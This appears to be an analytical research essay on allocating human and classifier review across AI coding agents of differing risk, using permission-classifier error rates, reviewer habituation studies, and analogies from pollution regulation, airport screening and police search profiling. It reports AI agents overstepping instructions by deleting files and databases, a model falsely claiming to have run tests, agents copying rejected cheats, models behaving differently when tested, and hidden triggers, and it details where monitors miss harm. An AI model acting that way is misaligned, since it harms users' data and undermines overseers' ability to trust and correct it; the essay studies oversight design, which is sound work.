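Governments can restrict how a model is used without banning it. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that EU agencies have been testing these models on secure infrastructure. If an agency runs a model on its own servers and blocks its internet access, the model can't send data to China. A hidden trigger could still make it write flawed code or delete files, so the agency would also need to check its work.

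Suppose one of the company's three models is Chinese. The company could reasonably keep it away from customers' personal data because of who might want that data. Whether a person should approve the model's deletions is a separate question, which the company can mostly answer by testing how all three models tidy the same folders.

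## How do the costs of mistakes decide how unequal the checks should be?

A company should decide how much more closely to watch a risky model than a safe one based on how often its checks raise false alarms or miss harm, and how bad each kind of mistake is.

### How often do people and classifiers get it wrong?

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier raised false alarms on 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

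The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate. Nine misses in 52 cases could easily come from a true rate between 9 and 30 percent. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

The classifier has two stages. The first, a fast filter, misses 6.6 percent of overeager actions and flags 8.5 percent of harmless ones. The second, a slower check of the flagged actions, cuts false alarms to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

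People did much worse in a later study. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for coding sessions. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier caught 89 percent of the same ones. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

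Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. But real users also approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. They reject 39 percent of its plans, so they seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing agents' code approved more of it over time. Among people who had reviewed code from at least two agents, the increase was about 9 percentage points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin, although this comparison is statistically weak.

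Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had also approved. It caught 90.3 percent of synthetic overeager actions, which the researchers used because OpenAI's ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The second figure therefore doesn't show that Auto-review is better than Anthropic's classifier.

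### Error rates depend on the work

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous jobs, such as clearing out old files when the request didn't say exactly which ones. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the unauthorised actions and raised false alarms on 19.8 percent of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the miss rate with Anthropic's figure of 17 percent, because they chose tasks that would be hard to judge.

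Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same kind of task on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The products' checkers approved 54 to 93 percent of out-of-scope actions and blocked 10 to 37 percent of authorised ones. Codex's checker blocked 7 percent of out-of-scope actions and 10 percent of authorised ones, so a block was no evidence that the agent had overstepped.

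Most of these mistakes happened because the user's request didn't say whose files the agent could delete, or in which part of the system. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence specifying this, the checkers missed only 8 to 26 percent of the same actions and raised fewer false alarms. The agents then repeated the tasks with the clearer requests, and none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The added sentences came from the test's answer key, so a real company's instructions would probably be less complete. Still, the three-model company could write better instructions for all its models at once, which might prevent more deletions than working out which model to distrust.

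Checkers can also fail because they read a command without seeing what it does. The command "make clean" usually removes leftover build files, but in a project with a faulty script it could delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a checker that first runs each command in a sandbox and then judges the effects. On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, 7.8 percent ended badly with this checker, compared with at least 35.3 percent for six existing systems. (The six included auto mode, but with a different model as its classifier.)

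### The same check on a risky model and a safe one

Suppose a company runs two invented models for a million actions each. One does harm in 1 of 1,000 actions and the other in 1 of 100,000. The company applies the same check to both, with Anthropic's published rates of 0.4 percent false alarms and 17 percent misses:

| Per million actions | Risky model | Safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1,000 | 10 |
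| Harmful actions flagged | 830 | 8 |
| Harmless actions flagged | about 4,000 | about 4,000 |
| Harmful actions missed | 170 | 2 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 17% | 0.2% |

The check flags about 4,800 of the risky model's actions and 4,000 of the safe model's. The totals are close because nearly all of both models' actions are harmless, so both produce about the same number of false alarms. But a reviewer would find real harm in about one of every six flags from the risky model and one of every 480 from the safe one. After dismissing 400 false alarms, the reviewer may well dismiss the next flag too, even if the harm is real.

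Real rates of serious misbehaviour may be closer to the safe model's. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. None triggered the highest level, and many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. However, OpenAI was monitoring for signs of misalignment, so these figures are little help in estimating how often agents delete the wrong folder by accident.

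### When is an action worth reviewing?

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead and *c* the cost of reviewing it. Without a review, the company expects to lose *p* × *L*. With a review that always catches harm, it pays *c* instead. So the company should review the action if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a review takes $2 of somebody's time. For the risky model, a review is worthwhile when the possible loss is above $2,000, because 1/1,000 of $2,000 is $2. For the safe model, the loss has to be above $200,000. This gives the company three policies, depending on what the agent might destroy:

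- If the loss would be under $2,000, review neither model.
- If it would be between $2,000 and $200,000, review only the risky model.
- If it would be over $200,000, review both.

The difference between the models matters only in the middle range of costs. A folder worth $10,000 is in that range, so the company should review only the risky model's deletions. But if an agent could delete a production database worth $1 million, the safe model's expected loss is $10 per deletion, five times the cost of a review. The company should then review both models' deletions, even though it knows one model is a hundred times safer than the other.

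These thresholds apply only if the reviewer catches every harmful action. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *r* of them, the review is worthwhile when *r* × *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent, the two thresholds rise to about $15,000 and $1.5 million, so a $2 review isn't worthwhile for the folder with either model, or for the database with the safe model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This can make sense if they review few enough changes to concentrate on each one.

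The rule also leaves out the damage a false alarm can do. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) includes it in OpenAI's formula for an automated code reviewer. The reviewer should report a possible bug only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of checking the report plus the expected damage from a false alarm. OpenAI accepted missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that bothers them too often.

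A false alarm in auto mode causes little disruption. Anthropic says it usually leads to one retry, and the software stops to ask a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's monitor for long-running work can pause the whole session until the user looks at it, so each false alarm there is more disruptive. If people get too many prompts, they may turn the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of the 290 reports it analysed to users who had let their agents act without asking.

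Criminal courts face a similar choice about how much evidence to demand. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, an article on forensic evidence, explains that the threshold with the best overall results depends on how many suspects are guilty. It also cites the legal scholar E. K. Cheng, who argues that courts must keep the risk of convicting an innocent person low even if another threshold would produce better results overall. A model has no such claim to protection, so a company can mostly decide by comparing the costs of mistakes, provided it includes the costs to users whose work it delays.

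### A cheap check first can make the treatment more equal

The company could run the classifier on both models' deletions and have a careful person review only some of them. A flag raises the probability of harm to 17 percent for the risky model and 0.2 percent for the safe one. With the $10,000 folder at stake, the expected losses are about $1,700 and $20, so a flagged deletion by either model is worth a $2 review. A deletion that the classifier lets through has an expected loss of $1.71 for the risky model and 2 cents for the safe one, so it isn't worth reviewing for either model.

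The classifier changes the company's best policy from reviewing only the risky model's deletions to reviewing only flagged deletions from either model. But it is a close call. If the classifier's true miss rate is 30 percent, the expected loss on the risky model's unflagged deletions rises to $3, and the company should review those too.

For the $1 million database, the expected losses on unflagged deletions are $171 for the risky model and $1.71 for the safe one. The company should therefore review every deletion by the risky model but only flagged deletions by the safe one. Unequal treatment is still worthwhile with a classifier, but the range of losses where this is true is higher than without one.

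### Sharing out a fixed number of checks

So far the company could buy as many reviews as it wanted. If its reviewers have time for only 200 a day, it has to decide how to divide them up. *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that checking people in proportion to their risk can be no better than checking them at random.

Press imagined a government that looks for one culprit by checking people at random, without recording whom it has cleared. Suppose one of two suspects is 16 times as likely as the other to be guilty, and officials can check one suspect each day. If they pick with equal chances, they take two days on average to check the guilty one. If they pick in proportion to risk, they check the likelier suspect on 16 days out of 17, and the average is still two days. They usually find the culprit sooner this way, but if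 the less likely suspect is guilty, they take 17 days on average to check him and keep checking an innocent person until then.

The best compromise is to check the likelier suspect four times as often, because four is the square root of 16. The average search time then falls to about one and a half days. More generally, if *p* is the probability that a person is guilty and *q* is the chance of checking that person each time, the average search time is the sum of *p*/*q* over everyone. Moving checks from one person to another stops shortening the search when *p*/*q*² is the same for everyone, which makes *q* proportional to the square root of *p*. Under this rule, a model 100 times as risky as another would get ten times as many checks.

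Press also considered checks that sometimes miss the culprit. If a check on the guilty person succeeds with probability *s*, the officials should check each person in proportion to the square root of *p*/*s*, so people whose guilt is harder to spot get more checks. If two models were equally risky but reviewers recognised the first one's harmful actions only a quarter as often as the second's, the first would get twice as many checks.

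### What if there is only one chance?

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, replied that Press had chosen the wrong goal for airports. A bomber needs to get past security only once, so officials should minimise the probability that he escapes the check that day. A strategy that would find him quickly on later trips doesn't help them.

In Meng's example, exactly one of 880 people is the culprit, and there are enough staff for 220 checks. Forty people each have a 1 percent chance of being the culprit, another 200 each have a 0.25 percent chance, and the other 640 share the remaining 10 percent.

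| Strategy | Checks on the 40 | Checks on the 200 | Checks on the 640 | Culprit escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 | 50 | 160 | 75% |
| Square root | 40 | 100 | 80 | 33.75% |
| Likeliest first | 40 | 180 | 0 | 15% |

Checking the most likely suspects first is best here, because the square-root rule uses 80 checks on a group that contains the culprit only one time in ten.

The ranking changes if the culprit keeps coming back and officials get many chances to catch him. If they check the same 220 people each time, a culprit who isn't on the list will never be caught. Under the other two strategies his chances of escaping shrink with every round:

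| Rounds of checks | Uniform | Square root | Same 220 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 33.75% | 15% |
| 5 | 24% | 6.7% | 15% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 2.7% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 15% |

From the fifteenth round on, uniform checks do better than the square-root rule. By then, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the people whom the square-root rule seldom checks. Meng proved that the best possible strategy moves towards uniform checks as the number of rounds grows. Knowing the probabilities still helps, though. In this example, the culprit's chance of escaping under the best strategy is always less than a third of his chance under uniform checks.

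### Which AI harms are like the bomber?

An agent's deletion of a live database resembles Meng's airport example. PocketOS lost its database and backups in nine seconds, so reviewing the log the next morning would have been too late. Sending a password to an attacker can't be undone either. For such actions, the company should put its limited approvals where the expected loss is greatest. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, a study of police frisks, similarly argues that officers could find almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks if they frisked only high-risk people.

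A safer model can create a greater expected loss than a riskier one. The expected loss is $10 when the safe model is about to delete the $1 million database, but only $1 when the risky model is about to delete a folder worth $1,000. A company with time for one review should check the safe model's deletion.

Searching for a persistent flaw is more like Press's problem. Suppose one model version often tells users that it ran tests when it didn't. Because it will keep doing this, auditors reading past logs have many chances to discover the flaw. They should read logs from all three models, with somewhat more from those they suspect. The comparison is imperfect because several models may have the flaw and users are harmed while the auditors search. If each day of delay does a lot of harm, the auditors should read even more from the model most likely to have the flaw.

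One company may therefore need both approaches for the same three models. It could concentrate approvals on the riskiest deletions and read a more even sample of the logs afterwards.

### What if the assumed probabilities are wrong?

Press and Meng both assume that officials know how likely each person is to be the culprit. Scientific American's *Face Value* calls accurate figures of this kind "a tall order". Companies often lack such figures for AI models, since most see too few serious incidents to tell whether one model is riskier than another. Press, quoted in UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010), defended uniform sampling partly because it is "robust against false assumptions".

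With only one chance, however, concentrated checks can still do better than uniform ones even when the risk estimates contain quite large errors. In Meng's example, officials believe there is a 10 percent chance that the culprit is among the 640 people they never check. Suppose the true figure is 50 percent, and the other two groups keep the same risk relative to each other. The culprit then escapes 53 percent of the time, which is much worse than the expected 15 percent but still better than the 75 percent under uniform checks. Concentrated checks do worse than uniform ones only if the true figure is above about 74 percent.

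The same error is much more damaging when the culprit has repeated chances. After ten rounds, he has a 53 percent chance of having escaped a fixed list, compared with 5.6 percent under uniform checks. These figures also assume that the culprit doesn't know who is on the list. If he does, he can send somebody who isn't on it.

The review threshold shows which error a company should worry about more. Suppose it believes a model is safe and skips the $2 review of deletions that could cost $10,000. If the model is the risky one, the company saves $2 per deletion but loses an expected $10, for a net loss of $8. If it reviews a safe model instead, it spends $2 to prevent an expected loss of 10 cents, for a net loss of $1.90. Wrongly trusting the model therefore costs about four times as much as wrongly distrusting it.

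A company that isn't sure which kind of model it has should therefore lean towards checking. At these prices, a review is worthwhile if there is at least a 20 percent chance that the model is the risky one. A new version with little testing would often reach that threshold, whoever made it. With losses of only $3,000, the chance would need to be about 66 percent to justify a review.

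## Where authorities have targeted their checks, has it worked?

The calculations so far assume that checking a model more often doesn't change how it behaves. But factories, employers and drivers may behave better when they expect more checks and worse when they expect fewer. Regulators who concentrated on the worst firms seem to have achieved more than they would have by treating every firm alike. Police who searched some racial groups more than others achieved much less by doing so.

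### Why would a firm obey a weak regulator?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it saw, and when it did, firms could expect a penalty well below the cost of obeying the rules. Firms still obeyed much of the time. *Regulatory Dealing* credits a possible explanation, published in 1988, to the economist Winston Harrington.

In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record. Firms with a bad record face more frequent inspections and higher fines, but they can return to the other group by complying. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) explain that in earlier models, a firm's penalty depended only on its behavior at the time.

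Suppose it costs a factory $10,000 a quarter to obey the rules, and the regulator treats its two groups as follows:

- In the lenient group, inspectors visit in one quarter out of ten on average. A factory they catch breaking the rules pays nothing but moves to the strict group.
- In the strict group, inspectors visit in half of all quarters. A factory they catch pays $4,000 and stays there, while a factory that passes returns to the lenient group.

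A factory that never obeys ends up in the strict group for good and pays an average of $2,000 a quarter in fines, or $24,000 over three years. A factory that obeys only while it is in the strict group spends about two quarters there, then breaks the rules for about ten quarters in the lenient group until inspectors catch it again. This costs it $20,000 over three years. Obeying part of the time is therefore cheaper than never obeying, even though the expected fine in any one quarter is a fifth of the cost of obeying.

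Inspectors visit this factory about twice in three years. If they visited just as often but ignored its record, its expected fines would be about $670 a quarter and it would never comply.

But a good record means little in this example. The factory breaks the rules the whole time it is in the lenient group, and it stays there only because inspectors haven't visited. A company that gives a model lighter checks after a few months with no problems found could be making the same mistake.

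Firms may also obey for other reasons. *Regulatory Dealing* suggests that the EPA tolerates some violations to get more compliance elsewhere, and Gray and Shadbegian (2005) mention research on social norms and corporate culture. Researchers have to compare targeting with something else to find out whether it works.

### Random inspections in Gujarat

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required, so it chose which plants to visit. Researchers working with the regulator tested the effect of adding visits without letting it choose where they went. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 high-polluting plants to extra inspections. Each of the 481 got at least one visit in the first quarter of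 the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter. The other 479 were inspected as before.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that inspections of industrial plants more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits were assigned at random, and they found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator decided where to go, it visited half the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits.

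The experiment gave treated plants more inspections but didn't let the regulator choose where the extra ones went. To separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of losing that choice, Duflo and colleagues used the results to model how the regulator picks plants and how plants respond. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That threefold advantage depends on the model being roughly right, whereas the weak effect of extra random inspections was measured in the experiment itself.

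The regulator's use of punishment helps explain the difference. In an earlier version of the research, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that the costs of regulation fell mainly on extreme polluters. The average inspection in the treated group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group. If inspectors rarely punish moderate polluters, sending more inspectors to them will have little effect.

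The regulator got these results despite having poor information about which plants were polluting, and the researchers thought better monitoring would reduce emissions further. The regulator's success is encouraging for a company with imperfect records of its AI models. But a dirty plant may pollute every day, so inspectors can learn a lot from one visit. A model that deletes the wrong folder once in 10,000 sessions is much harder to identify.

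### Tougher treatment for repeat offenders

The EPA enforces air pollution rules with a system like Harrington's. It labels serious and repeat offenders "high priority violators" and gives them closer scrutiny and higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effects of this escalation.

An earlier version of their paper describes how this worked at one Texas oil refinery. In 2011 someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the resulting leak put the refinery in the high-priority category. When it had another small release in 2012, the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control, including better emissions monitoring, and the EPA removed the high-priority label in 2013.

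Blundell and colleagues used seven years of data on nearly all plants in highly polluting industries, with 2.3 million quarterly observations. From the plants' decisions, they estimated how burdensome fines, the high-priority label and new equipment were for plants. They then simulated what the plants would do if every violator faced the same fines regardless of its status. In the published version, pollution damage rose by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same. To keep the damage constant, regulators would have had to collect 519 percent more in fines.

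No regulator has run this experiment. The results depend on the assumptions that plants weigh future fines against the cost of investing and that the researchers estimated those costs correctly. The working paper also found that escalating fines more steeply than the EPA already did would have made little difference, which supports some escalation but not the maximum possible.

The simulation removed the escalation in fines, so it is better evidence about punishing repeat offenders than about inspecting them more often. A company that requires approval for one model's deletions has added a check, but it can't fine the developer. In the working paper's simpler estimates, the high-priority label cost a plant as much as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, while an investment cost as much as a fine of $480,000. At those rates, the label alone would take 11 years to cost as much as the investment, so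 most of the pressure probably came from fines. Labelling a developer unsafe may likewise do little unless it also costs the developer money.

### Past injuries are a poor guide to where inspectors should go

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee each year. One OSHA programme listed dangerous workplaces and selected some at random for inspection, which let researchers measure the effect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 percent reduction.

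They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. These gains are again estimates of what would have happened, whereas the 9 percent reduction comes from random assignment.

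In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the same researchers criticise OSHA for giving priority to workplaces that had high injury rates in the past. Those workplaces may no longer be the most dangerous. Even if they are, an inspection does little good at a firm that won't fix what the inspector finds.

Both points apply to the company with three models. Last year's incidents may involve versions or permissions it no longer uses, and extra approvals won't help much if reviewers can't recognise a model's harmful deletions.

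Random inspections worked better in American workplaces than in Gujarat, even though both programmes started with high-risk sites. One possible reason is that Gujarat's regulator reserved its costly punishments for extreme polluters. The success of extra checks may therefore depend as much on what regulators do afterwards as on which sites they inspect.

### What can hit rates tell us about police searches?

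Police in Maryland were much more likely to search Black drivers' cars than white drivers' cars. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, proposed a test of whether racial prejudice explained this. It uses the hit rate, the share of searches that find a violation, and works as follows:

1. Unprejudiced police want to find as much contraband as they can for their effort, so they search more drivers from whichever group has the higher hit rate.
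2. Drivers in that group notice the risk and carry drugs less often, which lowers their hit rate.
3. This continues until the two groups have the same hit rate, even if police still search one group much more often.
4. Prejudiced police would keep searching a group they disliked after its hit rate had fallen below the other's. A lower hit rate for that group is therefore a sign of prejudice.

The 1999 version of the paper by Knowles and colleagues covers 1,582 searches of drivers, 63 percent of whom were Black. Police found drugs on 34 percent of the Black drivers they searched, 32 percent of the white drivers and 11 percent of the Hispanic drivers. The difference between Black and white drivers could easily be due to chance, so the researchers concluded that the data were consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers. By the same test, the lower rate for Hispanic drivers points to prejudice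 against them. The published version suggests that if police cared only about large drug finds, the test would show bias against white drivers.

The conclusion depends heavily on how the searches are modelled. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, Dharmapala and Ross allowed for the fact that police often don't see potential offenders, and distinguished between more and less serious offences. With these changes, the same Maryland data were consistent both with prejudice against Black men and with no prejudice. In *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches*, Persico and Todd (2008) continued to defend the test.

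A hit rate is also an average over all the searches police make, but a decision to search more or fewer people depends on the borderline cases. Economists call this the inframarginality problem. Suppose a company's reviewers read every session that has at least a 10 percent chance of containing a violation. Of the sessions they read, all of Model A's have a 12 percent chance, while half of Model B's have a 12 percent chance and half have a 60 percent chance. The hit rates are 12 percent for A and 36 percent for B, though the reviewers used the same standard for both.

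Reviewers already read all of B's sessions above the 10 percent threshold. If a manager moved reviewers from A to B because B has the higher hit rate, those reviewers would give up sessions from A with a 12 percent chance of a violation to read sessions from B with less than a 10 percent chance.

Knowles and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that drivers respond strongly to the risk of a search. In their model, if police aren't prejudiced, drivers adjust until everyone is equally likely to carry drugs, so the average driver is as likely to carry them as the borderline driver. The problem remains if drivers respond only weakly.

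### Five million speeding stops in Texas

Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, found a way to measure what happens in the borderline cases. They studied 5.0 million stops for speeding by Texas state troopers between 2009 and 2015:

| | White drivers | Hispanic drivers | Black drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops that led to a search | 0.76% | 1.23% | 2.20% |
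| Searches that found contraband | 36.5% | 24.9% | 33.0% |

Some troopers hardly ever searched anyone, while others searched drivers in at least 3 percent of stops. Chance largely determined which trooper stopped a speeding driver on a given stretch of road at a given time, so the researchers could compare troopers who had stopped similar people. Troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often. If troopers had searched the most suspicious drivers first, the extra searches would have found contraband less often, because the drivers would have been less suspicious.

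The researchers got similar results when they compared stops of the same driver by different troopers, and stops on either side of the border between two patrol areas. When individual troopers moved into areas where colleagues searched more, they searched more too. About a third of their extra searches found contraband, close to the overall hit rate. Troopers could apparently pick out a broad pool of suspicious drivers but couldn't tell which of them were most likely to have contraband.

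So the extra searches of Black and Hispanic drivers found no more contraband than searches of white drivers would have. Feigenberg and Miller estimated that searching all three groups at the same rate, without changing the total number of searches, would raise the hit rate from 35.1 to 35.9 percent, or about 90 more finds per million stops. That gain is small, but it means the unfairness of the unequal searches was not offset by finding more contraband. Among drivers with no arrest record by the end of the study, troopers were about three times as likely to search Black drivers as white ones.

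The differences between troopers are based on data from real stops, but the effect of equal searching is a prediction. It assumes that troopers would obey an order to search equally and wouldn't become less careful about whom they searched.

Feigenberg and Miller's later paper, *Class Disparities and Discrimination in Traffic Stops and Searches* (2025), compares stops of the same people in different vehicles. Troopers were more likely to search a driver in a low-status vehicle, and when the driver had a low income, these extra searches were less likely to find contraband. The researchers think this is partly because arresting poorer people causes troopers less hassle. Reviewers of AI agents could have a similar incentive to concentrate on whichever developer complains least.

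The three-model company could copy the Texas method by assigning sessions to reviewers at random. Some reviewers will investigate more of the distrusted model's sessions than other reviewers will. If those who investigate twice as many find twice as many violations, extra checks on that model are about as productive as the existing ones. If they find hardly any more, the company is probably already checking that model more than is useful.

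### Can targeting catch more offenders and still increase crime?

Legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues in *Against Prediction* (2007) that hit rates also measure the wrong thing. Police exist to reduce crime, and more successful searches may not do that. When the same number of officers concentrate on one group, they have less time for everyone else. Shalizi's *Harcourt contra divinationem* explains that people outside the targeted group may then commit more crime because they are less likely to be caught, and they usually outnumber the people in it.

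Suppose police search 10 percent of people in every group, then focus on one group that makes up a tenth of the population and offends more. They raise that group's search rate by 18 percentage points and cut everyone else's by 2, which keeps the total number of searches the same. Offending falls by 0.1 points in the targeted group for each point added to its search rate, and rises by 0.3 points among everyone else for each point cut from theirs.

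| | Targeted group | Everyone else | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Search rate before | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Search rate after | 28% | 8% | 10% |
| Offending before | 10% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Offending after | 8.2% | 5.6% | 5.86% |

Offending falls by 1.8 points in the targeted group, but this takes only 0.18 points off the total because the group is a tenth of the population. Offending rises by 0.6 points among everyone else, which adds 0.54 points to the total, so overall offending rises by 0.36 points. Even so, the police would appear to be doing better, because their hit rate would rise from 5.5 to 6.3 percent.

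If both groups changed their offending by 0.1 points for each point of searching, the two effects would cancel out. With a fixed number of searches and steady responses like these, targeting reduces crime only if the targeted group responds more strongly than everyone else. Harcourt thinks the targeted group may respond less, for example because its members have fewer legal ways to earn a living.

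Economists have replied that this is an argument against bad targeting. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008) argues that profiling is always efficient if officials do it properly. Police who knew how each group would respond could move their searches to wherever they prevented the most crime. A group that offends more may also have more room to reduce its offending. If both groups in the example changed their offending by the same proportion, the targeted group would respond twice as much in percentage points, because its offending rate started out twice as high. With responses of 0.1 and 0.05 points, targeting would lower total offending by 0.09 points.

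Profiling does not necessarily increase crime, but police can only tell whether it will if they know how each group responds. *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing* (Persico, 2002) derives exact conditions under which making police treat two groups equally lowers total crime. These conditions depend on what people in each group could earn legally, which officers deciding whom to search are unlikely to know.

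*Against Prediction* concedes that data on police searches lack the measurements needed to settle the question. Chalfin (2016) summarises studies in which 10 percent more police reduced crime by about 1 to 10 percent, depending on the study and the type of crime. But an average response to more police doesn't show whether one group responds more than another.

Some offenders may hardly respond to changes in how often people are checked. Moskos, in a review of Harcourt's book, objects that many street criminals don't weigh risks as Harcourt's argument assumes. In 2014 Texas sent many troopers to its border with Mexico in a well-publicised operation. Feigenberg and Miller found that searches there rose sharply while the share that turned up contraband barely changed, which suggests that the extra searches deterred few people from carrying it. They caution that larger or more visible changes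 might have more effect.

Harcourt also worries that offenders will switch methods. In *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (2006), he notes that hijackings fell sharply after airports installed metal detectors in 1973, while bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose proportionally more. However, metal detectors screen every passenger, so uniform checks that guard only one kind of target carry this risk too.

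### Should the worst offenders always get the most checks?

*Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence* (Manski, 2005) showed that it can be best to search a group that offends less, and not one that offends more, if searches deter only the first group.

Suppose police can search people in two groups. Each offence does $1,000 of harm, a search costs $90 and always stops an offence if there is one, and punishment costs nothing. In the first group, 8 percent of people offend however often police search them, so a search prevents $80 of harm on average, which is less than it costs. In the second group, only 5 percent would offend if there were no searches, and that share falls steadily to zero as the search rate approaches 100 percent. The first few searches of this group save nearly $100 each, half by stopping offences and half by deterring them. The best policy is to search 10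 percent of the second group and nobody in the first.

If searches were cheaper or offences more harmful, it would be worth searching both groups. If a search cost $50, for instance, police should search everyone in the first group, because each search would prevent $80 of harm. Manski's result therefore allows for searching people whom authorities can't deter. But authorities need to know how people respond as well as how often they offend, and he points out that they rarely do.

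### Developers can respond, but models may not

A developer is more like the Texas refinery than a driver with drugs in the car, because it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years and can spend money on fixing its product. Closer checks that end when the developer fixes a problem could therefore work. The three-model company could tell the developer that it will drop the approval requirement once a new version passes the company's deletion tests. One small customer probably won't influence a large developer this way, but a government or a cloud provider that resells many models might.

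Harcourt's argument applies to developers too. If customers watch one distrusted developer closely and relax their checks on the others, those others have less reason to be careful. If the trusted developers' models do 90 percent of the work, even a small decline in their safety could outweigh a large improvement by the distrusted developer. Customers should therefore find out whether trusted developers are testing as thoroughly as before, even if their models have had few incidents.

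A model version can't invest in fixing itself the way a developer can, so requiring approval for its deletions won't necessarily make it attempt fewer bad ones. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but about a third of the agents that saw a rejected cheat copied it. Some models behave better when they detect a test, so they might also respond to visible monitoring. But nobody has shown that a company can rely on this to keep an agent from deleting files.

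If a model doesn't respond to monitoring, Harcourt's objection no longer applies, since a safe model won't start deleting more folders because the company is watching another one. The company can go back to comparing expected losses, but it loses the deterrence that regulators get from inspections. Manski distinguishes searches before an offence, which can prevent and deter it, from searches afterwards, which can only deter. An approval prompt can still stop a bad deletion by a model that ignores incentives, but reading that model's logs the next day helps only if somebody then tightens its permissions, rewrites its instructions or gets the developer to fix it.

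## Does closer monitoring of some models distort the evidence about them?

Closer monitoring distorts the evidence if people compare models' incident counts without accounting for how many sessions were reviewed. Suppose two models each overstep their instructions in 1 percent of sessions. Reviewers read 600 sessions from Model A and 400 from Model B, and find six incidents for A and four for B. A manager who sees only those totals will think A is 50 percent worse. If she then gives A more of the reviewers' time, the gap in incident counts will probably widen next month.

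The distortion is smallest for accidents that people notice anyway. PocketOS would have noticed that its database was gone even if nobody had been reading logs. The distortion is largest for problems that are easy to miss, such as an agent that says it ran tests when it didn't.

### An urn that learns from its own checks

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that sends police wherever past records show the most crime. They represented it with an urn of coloured balls. For two AI models, the urn works like this:

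1. The urn starts with 60 red balls for Model A and 40 black balls for Model B, to match a first split of checks of 60 to 40.
2. The company draws a ball, puts it back and checks one session from the model of that colour.
3. If the check finds an incident, the company adds another ball of the same colour. If it finds nothing, the urn stays as it was.
4. The company draws again, and so on.

Suppose a company gives model A 60 percent of its checks and model B 40 percent. If both models have the same true incident rate, the company should end up dividing its checks equally, but it usually doesn't. Because A gets 60 percent of the checks, it produces about 60 percent of the recorded incidents, which seems to justify giving it 60 percent of the next checks.

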